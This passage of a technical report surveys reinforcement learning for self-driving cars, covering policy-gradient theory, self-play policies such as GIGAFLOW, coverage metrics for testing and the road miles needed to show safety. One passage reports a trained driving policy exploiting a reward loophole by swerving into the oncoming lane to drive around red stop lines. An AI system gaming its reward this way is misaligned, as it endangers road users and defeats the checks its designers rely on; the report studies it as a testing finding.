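Many driving systems avoid part of this problem by using policy-gradient methods, such as the PPO algorithm in CLEAR. These methods raise the expected return J(θ) by following its gradient:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a) ]

The expectation is over the states and actions that the current policy produces, and Q is the value of that policy. The program can estimate this gradient from its own drives. If it uses full returns for Q, it does not bootstrap, so the deadly triad does not arise. With accurate gradients and small enough steps, J improves until the gradient vanishes.

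For a table of action preferences, the point where the gradient vanishes is the global optimum. The economics survey reports a proof by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that the gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal, provided training starts from a wide enough range of states. This property fails with function approximation. The natural policy gradient, a refined version of the method, then reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on how well the chosen class of policies suits the problem.

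Even the result for tables says little about speed. In the merging example, accelerating was worth 0.635 more than braking. If the policy accelerates with probability p, the gradient with respect to its preference for accelerating is

p(1 − p) × 0.635

At p = 0.5 this is 0.16. At p = 0.001 it is 0.0006, so once a policy has learned to brake almost every time, it changes about 250 times more slowly. These plateaus multiply in long problems. The survey cites a result that the number of steps the basic method needs can be doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential) in 1/(1 − γ).

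Large steps can also make the policy worse, because the gradient describes only small changes. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities. In theory, this guarantees that every update improves the expected return, but the steps it permits are too small to be usable, so practical versions apply a looser limit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a simpler method. If a good action has a probability of 10%, then under a typical setting, raising it above 12% in one update brings no further gain in the training objective. PPO is easier to run than TRPO, but it does not guarantee improvement.

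Most practical policy-gradient methods also replace full returns with a learned value function, called a critic, to reduce noise. Mehta and Meyn observe that policy-gradient methods with critics have a much stronger theory than Q-learning, but that this theory depends on following the true gradient, and the versions now in favour depart from it to reduce noise.

### How far the results reach neural networks

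Nearly all the convergence results above concern linear functions. For a linear function, the best fit to a set of targets is unique, and training can find it. A neural network may have several best fits, and training may stop at a fit that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Kang adds that even if training always found a best fit, a small change in the targets could cause a large jump in the fitted values, so convergence would require assumptions that nobody can verify in practice.

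Some results do cover neural networks. Liu and colleagues list four analyses of Q-learning with such networks, but all four modify the basic algorithm, for example with a target network or a cap on the parameters, and two assume that the data already come from a nearly optimal policy. The economics survey also describes a 2023 result by Mattie Fellows and colleagues that refreshing a target network infrequently enough can stabilise nonlinear functions with off-policy data. This result must depend on further conditions, because in Kang's linear example the parameter nearly doubles at each refresh even when fitting is complete between refreshes.

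Another approach is to restrict the network so that linear theory applies. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) replaces the projection with operations that only take averages. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so the update remains a contraction and the algorithm converges to a single answer, which may differ from the optimal values by an approximation error. Wang applies this to a neural network by freezing every layer except the output layer. The guarantee therefore covers training on top of features the network has already learned, but not the learning of those features.

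For policy gradients, the result by Agarwal and colleagues extends to smooth policy classes that include neural networks. It guarantees a policy within some distance of the optimum, and that distance depends on how well the network can approximate the values that training requires. Nobody can calculate the distance for a driving network without knowing those values.

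## How well do deep driving policies hold up outside their training conditions?

No convergence theorem covers a complete driving network, so the case for using one depends on experiments. The best results come from self-play, in which one network drives every vehicle in a simulator and learns from all of them at once. Some policies trained this way drive well on maps and in traffic not included in their training, but others fail when the traffic behaves differently. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and recorded scenes.

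### Self-play at scale

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result. The team, at Apple, built GIGAFLOW, a simulator with up to 150 road users per world, and used PPO to train a six-million-parameter network in it. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

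The network's inputs are the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users, plus points that mark lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. Its training included no camera images or human drivers. Each simulated driver has its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver receives its own weights as input but not anyone else's, and must learn to cope with all the others.

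The team then tested one trained policy, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups had built: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. The policy beat the best specialised system on each. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. They attributed most of the others to scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping, or to simulated drivers that swerved into the car.

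In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. The two figures are not comparable, because in the simulator the same network drove every vehicle, with settings that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The Waymax scenes cover less than 100 metres each, so five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes is at least one per 880 kilometres or so. This is not an ordinary crash rate either, because the scenes are so short and often start in the middle of an interaction. But the gap between 880 and 3 million kilometres shows how much such figures depend on the test.

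GIGAFLOW leaves out perception, and its developers state that all their work took place in simulation. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extend self-play to policies that drive from camera images. Their training has three stages:

- A small teacher network learns by reinforcement learning from lists of objects, as in GIGAFLOW. It trains for 25 billion steps of 0.3 seconds, or about 240 years of driving.
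- A larger student network drives in a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. In each situation the student reaches, the teacher demonstrates what it would do next, and the student learns to match it.
- The student's vision layers learn to treat real camera images like the simple drawings, while its planning layers stay frozen.

Rowe and colleagues tested the self-play policy on HUGSIM, which lets the car drive through photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes. The policy scored 38.5, the highest of the systems compared, but completed only about half of each route on average. The same network trained to copy human drivers scored 35.7. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the self-play policy scored 21.6 and the copying network 32.5. The self-play policy often yielded and got stuck, while the copying network drove fast enough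 to get away. Across all scenes, the self-play policy was travelling at an average of 1.95 metres per second when it collided, compared with 5.27 for the copying network.

On NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that uses recorded camera data, the self-play policy scored 50.1 and the copying network 48.3. The copying network reached 54.7 when it also trained on simulated recoveries from bad positions. The gains are modest, and neither benchmark involves driving a real car.

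### How practice can stand in for visits

These results partly address the objection that a car cannot try every action in every state. GIGAFLOW's training run contained about a trillion state transitions. Even if no state were repeated, those transitions would cover at most one in a trillion of the 10²⁴ states in the coarse six-vehicle table described earlier. The policy still drives competently in scenes that were not in its training, so it must be applying what it learned in some states to others.

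Self-play also makes useful situations more common. Reckless drivers create emergencies that ordinary traffic seldom contains, and every vehicle's experience trains the same network. GIGAFLOW discards up to 80% of its training samples, dropping those in which the action turned out about as well as the network expected. This is close to the remedy that Liu and Feng's rarity theorem suggests, but GIGAFLOW's training data contain far more dangerous moments to begin with.

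Some skills appear only after a great deal of this practice. In one test, a crash blocks several motorway lanes and all the traffic must merge into the one that remains. After a billion transitions, only cars that start near the open lane get through. After 10 billion, cars from the far lane sometimes get through too, and after 100 billion, all the cars do so reliably.

Longer training cannot give a policy experience of anything its simulator leaves out. Rowe and colleagues note that their box world has no debris, unusual obstacles, weather or changes in lighting. A policy trained there would have no experience of a mattress on the motorway. It might still handle one correctly because a mattress resembles a parked car, but only a test with a mattress could show whether it does.

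### Other maps and other drivers

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed the GIGAFLOW approach using a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers hope to deploy a car. Their two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on a standard set of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW scored 93. In Waymax, they collided in 4.3% and 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW.

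This was not an exact replication, because its two networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. The network that drove better hit other vehicles on the CARLA routes about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. It lost points mainly on traffic lights, stop signs and unfinished routes.

Some red-light violations came from a loophole in the training simulator. The reward penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. Sisask and colleagues found this behaviour in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator.

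The policies were also sensitive to how the car responds to its controls. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. They improved only after training randomly changed the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including these changes in the policy's inputs.

A third weakness comes from training a policy with copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 encounters. The policy had learned its own convention, which works as long as both drivers share it, but a human on the side road would not expect the car on the main road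 to give way.

*SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. To make self-play more human-like, it adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of human data for the same purpose.

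*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much driving policies depend on familiar traffic. The study used 1,000 scenes full of interactions from Waymo's recordings and varied whether the other vehicles were copies of a self-play policy, vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following formula, or human drivers replayed from the recording. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

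| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Both combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

The self-play policy loses about 35% of its score when it moves from self-play traffic to replayed human drivers. The rule-based planner, which was not trained on any traffic, loses 29%, so much of the drop may reflect harder traffic, for instance because replayed drivers cannot react to the car.

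The collision rates are stronger evidence of overfitting. The policy caused almost no collisions in self-play traffic, but about ten times as many in IDM traffic. The collision rate in IDM traffic did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training, so more self-play practice did not prepare the policy for a different kind of driver.

GIGAFLOW handled IDM traffic in Waymax, and Distelzweig and colleagues credit its randomised reward weights, which expose the policy to different driving styles during training. They also question one of the benchmarks on which GIGAFLOW did well, a widely used set of nuPlan scenes. A rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 out of 100 on those scenes, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers.

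### Traffic that looks for weaknesses

Training can also adapt the traffic to the policy's current weaknesses. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, in which a second network proposes plausible paths for another vehicle. The method favours paths that lower the driving policy's expected reward, trains the policy against them, and repeats the process. The experiments used scenes from Waymo's recordings and six reinforcement learning algorithms.

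Policies trained only with replayed traffic crashed on average in 20.9% of replayed test scenes and 37.4% of scenes with ADV-0's attacker. Training with ADV-0 lowered these rates to 15.9% and 28.9%. It also reduced crashes against CAT, an attacker from earlier work, from 36.8% to 27.1%, so the improvement was not limited to ADV-0's own attacker. But a policy that crashes in 16% of ordinary scenes is far from roadworthy, and the results are better evidence about training methods than about the best current driving policies.

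The paper also proves a lower bound on the policy's expected return in real traffic. It equals the return against the attacker minus

(γ√2 / (1 − γ)) × V_max × √D

Here V_max is the largest possible value, and D measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from a model of ordinary traffic. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 140, so the subtracted amount exceeds V_max unless D is below about 0.00005. An attacker that differs enough from ordinary traffic to be useful usually makes the bound too loose to support a safety claim. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays within a limited distance of the model.

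### A stunt controller under changed conditions

The largest reported drop in performance comes from a very different task, the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a learned J-turn controller whose reported success rate of 90.11% came from simulated attempts on dry asphalt with a single starting condition.

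The test covered 1,152 simulated trials, one for every combination of four weather settings, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds at which the spin begins, three headings at which it ends, two times of day and three lengths of follow-up. To pass, the car had to turn to within 10 degrees of 180 and stop rotating and sliding before the controller handed back control. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed. The stricter definition of success explains little of the drop, because only 215 trials (18.7%) completed the turn at all.

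Several factors mattered:

- **Waiting time.** No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. With longer waits, between 17% and 27% passed.
- **Switching points.** With the spin starting at 10 metres per second, between 37.5% and 56.2% of trials passed, depending on the heading at which it ended. Six of the twelve combinations of speed and heading never succeeded.
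- **Weather.** About 20% of trials passed in clear and cloudy conditions, 22.6% in rain and 4.9% in fog. The fog trials also began with the car already rolling, so fog may not be the cause.

Time of day and length of follow-up made almost no difference.

The 16.9% figure exaggerates how badly the controller copes with new conditions. The switching points are part of the controller, so changing them is more like altering the policy than changing the road. With the best combination of switching points, 54 of 96 trials passed. None of the 24 trials with the shortest wait passed, so the pass rate for the other 72 was 75%. That is still well below 90%, but a much smaller drop than the one to 16.9%.

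The simulator has faults too, since it produced sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can generate on asphalt. A real Mini Cooper completed both of its J-turns in a car park at a lower speed, which the simulations had suggested was safe.

A J-turn is an imperfect guide to ordinary driving for other reasons. The controller follows a fixed schedule of five phases and cannot undo a late switch between them, whereas a normal driving policy updates its action several times a second and can correct a small mistake. The stunt also takes the tyres to their limit, where small changes in grip or starting position matter most, while an ordinary driver keeps a margin. On the other hand, the trials involved no other road users and no perception errors, which cause much of the difficulty in traffic. The testing method does carry over to ordinary driving. Testers can vary what training held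 fixed and judge the result by a standard that training did not use.

### Why unfamiliar conditions cause failures

A network can learn to rely on incidental features, which accompany the right action in training but are not the reason it is right. Suppose every simulated pedestrian steps out near a marked crossing. A policy that slows down for the markings will score as well in training as one that slows down for people, but it will not slow down for a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere.

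*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies often fail even though the relevant object is in view, because they give more weight to fixed parts of the road than to moving vehicles. Its method estimates which parts of an image influence a decision and calculates the share that falls outside the regions relevant to driving. These estimates are indirect evidence, since a highlighted region need not have caused the decision. A more direct test is to remove a feature and see what changes, as Sisask and colleagues did with the give-way line.

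Small errors also compound. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance at each decision of drifting into a state absent from its training data, and cannot recover once it does. On average, it will be in unfamiliar states for about 11 of the first 50 decisions and about 37 of the first 100, so doubling the length of the drive more than triples the time in those states. A policy that can recover avoids this disproportionate growth.

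Rowe and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. They trained a simpler version of their camera-based network in three ways and tested each on HUGSIM. Copying alone scored 18.6. Letting the student drive while the teacher corrected it in the states it reached raised the score to 30.1, and having the student drive all the other cars as well raised it to 33.2. In one example, a car starts near the edge of the road. The self-play policy slows down and steers back, while a policy trained to copy recordings of human drivers, which contain few such recoveries, drifts off.

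Chance during training can also cause failure. Each run starts from random parameters and explores at random, so two runs of the same program gather different experience and produce different policies. In Mehta and Meyn's small example, an extreme case, about half the runs settled on a poor policy. The ADV-0 driving experiments ran each algorithm five times. For policies trained with replayed traffic, the crash rate in replayed scenes averaged 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points between runs. If runs vary independently, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points.

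This makes small improvements hard to establish. Letting ADV-0's attacker keep learning lowered the crash rate in replayed scenes from 16.7% to 15.9%, but a comparison of two single runs could easily hide or reverse a gain that small. It also matters for assurance because test results apply only to the network tested, and a retrained version might have the same average crash rate but fail in different places.

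### Reinforcement learning in deployed fleets

Waymo has the longest driverless record of any company discussed here, at more than 200 million miles. It trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. The Critic model that grades its simulated driving during training also checks the millions of miles the cars drive each week, along with tens of billions in simulation, for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving.

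PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it uses self-play to rehearse difficult negotiations with other drivers millions of times. As at Waymo, a separate layer checks the trajectories the learned policy proposes. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it does not show how much self-play improves the truck's driving.

Outsiders cannot work out how much reinforcement learning contributes to Waymo's safety record, because the same cars also rely on lidar, radar, detailed maps, large models trained on recorded data and the onboard checking layer. Measuring that contribution would require testing two versions of the driver, identical except that only one was trained with reinforcement learning, on the same roads or in a simulator that outsiders trust. Waymo could run that comparison, but its public descriptions of the training do not include one. Its road record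 also covers only the places and conditions in which the company chooses to operate, so it does not show how the policy would cope outside them.

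## How do testers measure which situations they have covered?

Passing 10,000 simulated merges shows little about a policy if the lane was empty in nearly all of them. Testers therefore try to measure coverage, meaning how much of the range of situations that matter their tests have reached. The accepted ways of measuring coverage in ordinary software do not work for neural networks, and the substitutes all have serious weaknesses.

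### Why code coverage fails for a network

Suppose a programmer writes a merging rule by hand that makes the car brake if the gap is under 12 metres and accelerate otherwise. A test with a gap of 30 metres runs only the second branch. Branch coverage, the share of branches that the tests have run, is 50%, so the tester knows to add a test with a gap under 12 metres. Other criteria count executed lines or complete paths through the program. Full coverage doesn't prove the program correct, since 12 metres may be the wrong threshold, but gaps in coverage show which code is untested.

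Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, doesn't show which driving situations a neural network has been tested on. The network runs the same code for an empty road as for a child in front of the car, multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Everything it has learned is in the weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code for most of the networks tested.

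Code coverage also depends on the assumption that inputs which run the same part of a program either all fail or all pass, so one test can represent many (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*). Any substitute that counts a whole group of situations as covered after one test needs a similar assumption.

### Cells of the state space

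The most direct substitute divides the state space into cells and measures the share that contain at least one visited state. With the 10²⁴ cells of the earlier six-vehicle table, that share would always be practically zero. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) therefore compresses the states first, using a method called t-SNE that places similar states close together on a flat map. The coverage score is the share of the map's grid squares that contain a state.

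Kusari tried this on cartpole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Choosing starting states to fill gaps in coverage raised the score by 19.5% and the reward by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs. Both also rose in a highway simulator, but that comparison used a single run.

The main objection is that the grid extends only as far as the states already visited. If the simulator never produces an icy ramp, its absence does not lower the score. Kusari also computes a new map for each batch of episodes, so the same square can stand for different states in different batches. Kusari calls the result a "pseudo" measure, for which a higher value is better but no value means that coverage is complete. The measure also describes only which states were visited in training and does not show whether the policy handled them well.

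### Combinations of factors

Most testers of automated vehicles describe a scenario by factors such as road type, weather, light and the behaviour of the nearest vehicle, and divide each factor into a few values. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated driving tests, defines the coverage of one factor as

values that appear in at least one test / all permitted values

A few scenarios can reach 100% coverage when each factor is scored separately. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of approach angle (8 ranges) and of initial distance (9 ranges) from more than 1,000 scenarios. Nine well-chosen scenarios would have achieved the same two scores while covering only 9 of the 72 combinations of angle and distance.

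Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors with five values each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take almost 19 years to test at one minute each. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of each other factor. This makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover (45 pairs of factors with 25 combinations each), and each test covers 45 of them. At least 25 tests are necessary because any two factors have 25 combinations. Fifty are enough because a standard design covers all pairs among six factors in 25 tests, and using it twice with the factors arranged differently covers all ten.

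Pairwise tests can miss any failure that occurs only when three or more factors take particular values. For example, the car might crash only when the sun is low, a motorcycle is behind a truck and the truck speeds up. Any three factors with five values each have 125 combinations, so 50 tests can include at most 40% of them.

| Values that must coincide | Combinations of those factors | Most that 50 tests can include |
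|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100% |
| 3 | 125 | 40% |
| 4 | 625 | 8% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1.6% |

Fifty random tests would include the motorcycle case about 33% of the time, so for failures of this kind the pairwise design is little better than random selection. *WM-Cov* includes pairs in its score because driving failures often come from interactions between factors, but that reason applies equally to interactions among three or four factors.

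Listing situations requires dividing continuous quantities into ranges, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that these divisions are arbitrary. If 10 to 20 metres is treated as one value, a test at 18 metres counts as covering the whole range, even if the policy fails at 11. The list can also never be complete, because testers can always find another type of scenario, as Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*

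### Whether one test can represent its neighbours

Testers often try to save effort by choosing the hardest case in a group. If a car can merge safely when the approaching vehicle is 40 metres away, it should also manage at 60. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot "rational" if passing a harder test implies passing the easier ones. They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation, four modular and four end-to-end.

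Most of the eight systems did not have this property. When merging at a give-way sign, three of the end-to-end systems had irrational safety failures in 1.7%, 4.2% and 4.9% of tests. Apollo, a modular system, was irrationally cautious in 12.7% of tests. All eight also had safety failures close to the point where the car should switch from waiting to going, with rates ranging from 0.8% to 31.5% of merging tests. A single test in a cell is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the cell, especially near that switch.

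A car may also pass a test without having to react to anything. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe two vehicles that approach a merge point at the same constant speed and can collide only within five metres of it. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, a car that ignores the other vehicle will still pass.

### Situations and behaviour

Situation coverage counts the different arrangements and circumstances that a set of tests has produced, while behaviour coverage measures how varied the actions within those tests are. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight 99-metre road. Some moved at random, some stepped out when the car came close, and some had been trained with Q-learning to choose when to cross. A test counted as useful if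 a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

Random pedestrians covered by far the most actions and, when there were few pedestrians, the most situations. But with one pedestrian, only 3.8% of their tests were useful, compared with 16% for the Q-learning pedestrians. With five pedestrians, 22.8% and 40.2% were useful, respectively.

Part of the difference in situation coverage comes from the set-up. Each test stopped as soon as it became useful, so random pedestrians had longer to produce new situations. The study also left out whether the car passed or failed. It still shows that a tester who only maximised coverage would choose the pedestrians that challenge the car least.

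### Neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Pei and colleagues introduced it to replace code coverage. In their tests, a random input that executed all of a network's code typically activated fewer than 10% of its neurons.

DeepXplore alters existing inputs both to activate more neurons and to make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Because the tool searched for disagreement as well as coverage, these results do not show that increasing coverage alone reveals errors.

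Later studies tested that link directly, and the results were mostly poor:

- Aghababaeyan and colleagues used four image datasets and five networks, and grouped similar errors so that each group counted as one fault. On natural images, they found no correlation between the coverage measures and the number of faults a test set revealed. A measure of how varied the images were, which needs no access to the network, did much better.
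- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with one standard score of how well a network resists small changes to its input.
- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, report that coverage-driven testing uncovers fewer defects than searching along the network's gradient. But retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so coverage may still lead testers to some defects that the other method misses.

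These experiments used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about driving policies. In any network, the definition also counts neurons one at a time, so it misses combinations, as single-factor coverage does. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A face activates the first and a red car activates the second, so coverage is complete, but the network may still mistake a clown for a car.

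*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) catalogues the many refinements researchers have proposed. One of the more promising, NLC, was designed to consider whole layers and the distribution of their outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. Its values have no upper limit, so no score can show that testing is complete.

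### Estimating what nobody has seen

Every measure so far needs a list of things to cover. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does not. It estimates the missing mass, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes as the total probability of everything absent from the sample:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n

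Here n is the number of recorded events and N₁ is the number whose type was recorded only once. If a fleet records 10,000 events and 50 of them are of a type recorded only once, about 50/10,000 = 0.5% of future events will be of a type it has never recorded.

The reason is that an event picked at random from the record has a 0.5% chance of being a one-off, with nothing like it among the other 9,999. The share of one-offs therefore indicates how often an additional event is new.

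The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort events into types. It is 100% if they record speeds so precisely, say to the nearest millimetre per second, that every event is unique, and zero if they use only "merge" and "not a merge". It also does not measure how many unseen types there are or how dangerous they are. If the missing 0.5% consists of a million equally likely types, finding and fixing 1,000 of them lowers their combined probability only to 0.4995%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail of this kind, discovering enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive.

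One sighting is rarely enough to show that a policy can handle a type of event, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with too little data as well as those with none. Developers who recalculate the estimate after every test, and stop once it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* with an upper bound that holds with high probability however often developers check it. They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, not cars.

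All of this assumes that past and future driving events are independent draws from the same distribution. A summer's driving in Phoenix can give a very low estimate but no information about ice in Chicago. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a known difference between testing and deployment, but a company entering a new city does not know in advance how often each situation will occur there.

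### Sifakis's argument and the statistical reply

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, thinks there is no scientific basis for claiming that robotaxis are safe, because the theory of coverage that exists for traditional software has no equivalent for automated vehicles. Engineers need such a theory to show that their tests have included every possible dangerous situation, he told Xiao Yisi in an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*In Conversation with Turing Award Winner Sifakis*, 2026).

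Sifakis rejects the ten billion or more simulated miles that some US companies cite, because nobody has shown how those miles correspond to real ones. Nor does he think that checking manoeuvres separately is enough. A car has about 15, he says, and their combinations need checking again. Fifteen manoeuvres make 3,375 possible sequences of three, even before traffic and weather vary. (Sifakis has advised CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, since June.)

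Zhao and colleagues had already published what amounts to a reply. They agree that scenario testing lacks a sound rule for when to stop, but argue that even 100% coverage would leave the remaining risk unknown. They propose to estimate the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario instead:

risk = Σ (share of driving in scenario type i) × (failure probability in type i)

If 5% of merges involve a motorcycle, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of those and one in 100,000 of the rest, it fails in about one in 17,000 merges overall. Testers can estimate the same figure without a list of situations by sampling merges at random, in the proportions in which they occur, and counting failures. The count includes any failures of types that nobody had imagined.

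Random testing can also be the better way to find faults. Suppose testers divide their tests equally among 100 scenario types. A type that makes up 0.1% of driving gets ten times as many tests as it would in random driving, but one that makes up 20% gets only a twentieth as many. If the fault is in the common type, random driving will probably find it sooner. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average, so fixing many faults may not make a system much safer.

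The statistical approach requires testers to know how often each kind of situation occurs. If motorcycles are actually present in 10% of merges, the risk in the example nearly doubles. The usual models also assume that scenarios are independent and that the probability of failure stays constant, though every software update may change it. A coverage argument doesn't need these frequencies, but it must assume that the list of situations is complete and that one test can represent each group. Hauer and colleagues' observation counts against the first assumption, and Sifakis's own experiments with Li count against the second.

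The statistical reply is right that evidence about risk does not require a complete list of situations, so Sifakis's conclusion is too strong as stated. His proposal in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) is also closer to the reply than the interview suggests. He asks for coverage criteria based on statistics of real-world situations, so that tests include all the hazardous ones with high probability. But he also wants failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour for safety-critical tasks, and Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot demonstrate reliability that high.

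## How many road miles would show that a policy is safe?

Counting crashes on real roads doesn't require a list of the situations a car might face, but serious crashes are so rare that a useful count takes a great many miles. Robotaxis have now driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries, but not yet enough to show a reduction in deaths.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has a probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

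(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If this chance is only 5%, a car with risk r would rarely produce such a clean record, so the record rules out a risk that high with 95% confidence. For any required confidence C, setting the chance equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, the distance that must be driven without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that 275 million miles without a death would be needed, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Demonstrating Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take 300 million hours without a failure.

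The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. A car with half the human death rate would usually fail too, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the distance needed to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

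### Why a modest improvement takes far more

Showing that a car is slightly better than human drivers means telling two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ) ]²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of passing. If the car causes 20% fewer deaths, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance the human rate predicts 124 deaths and the car's rate 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect. Over 275 million miles the two predictions are 3.0 and 2.4, which no test could separate. An improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles.

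Large improvements are much easier to show. A car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers has an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with two deaths or fewer, which would be enough to show that it is safer than they are. Improvements in injuries also take fewer miles to show, because injuries are more common than deaths. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles, about a seventieth of the distance needed to show the same improvement in deaths.

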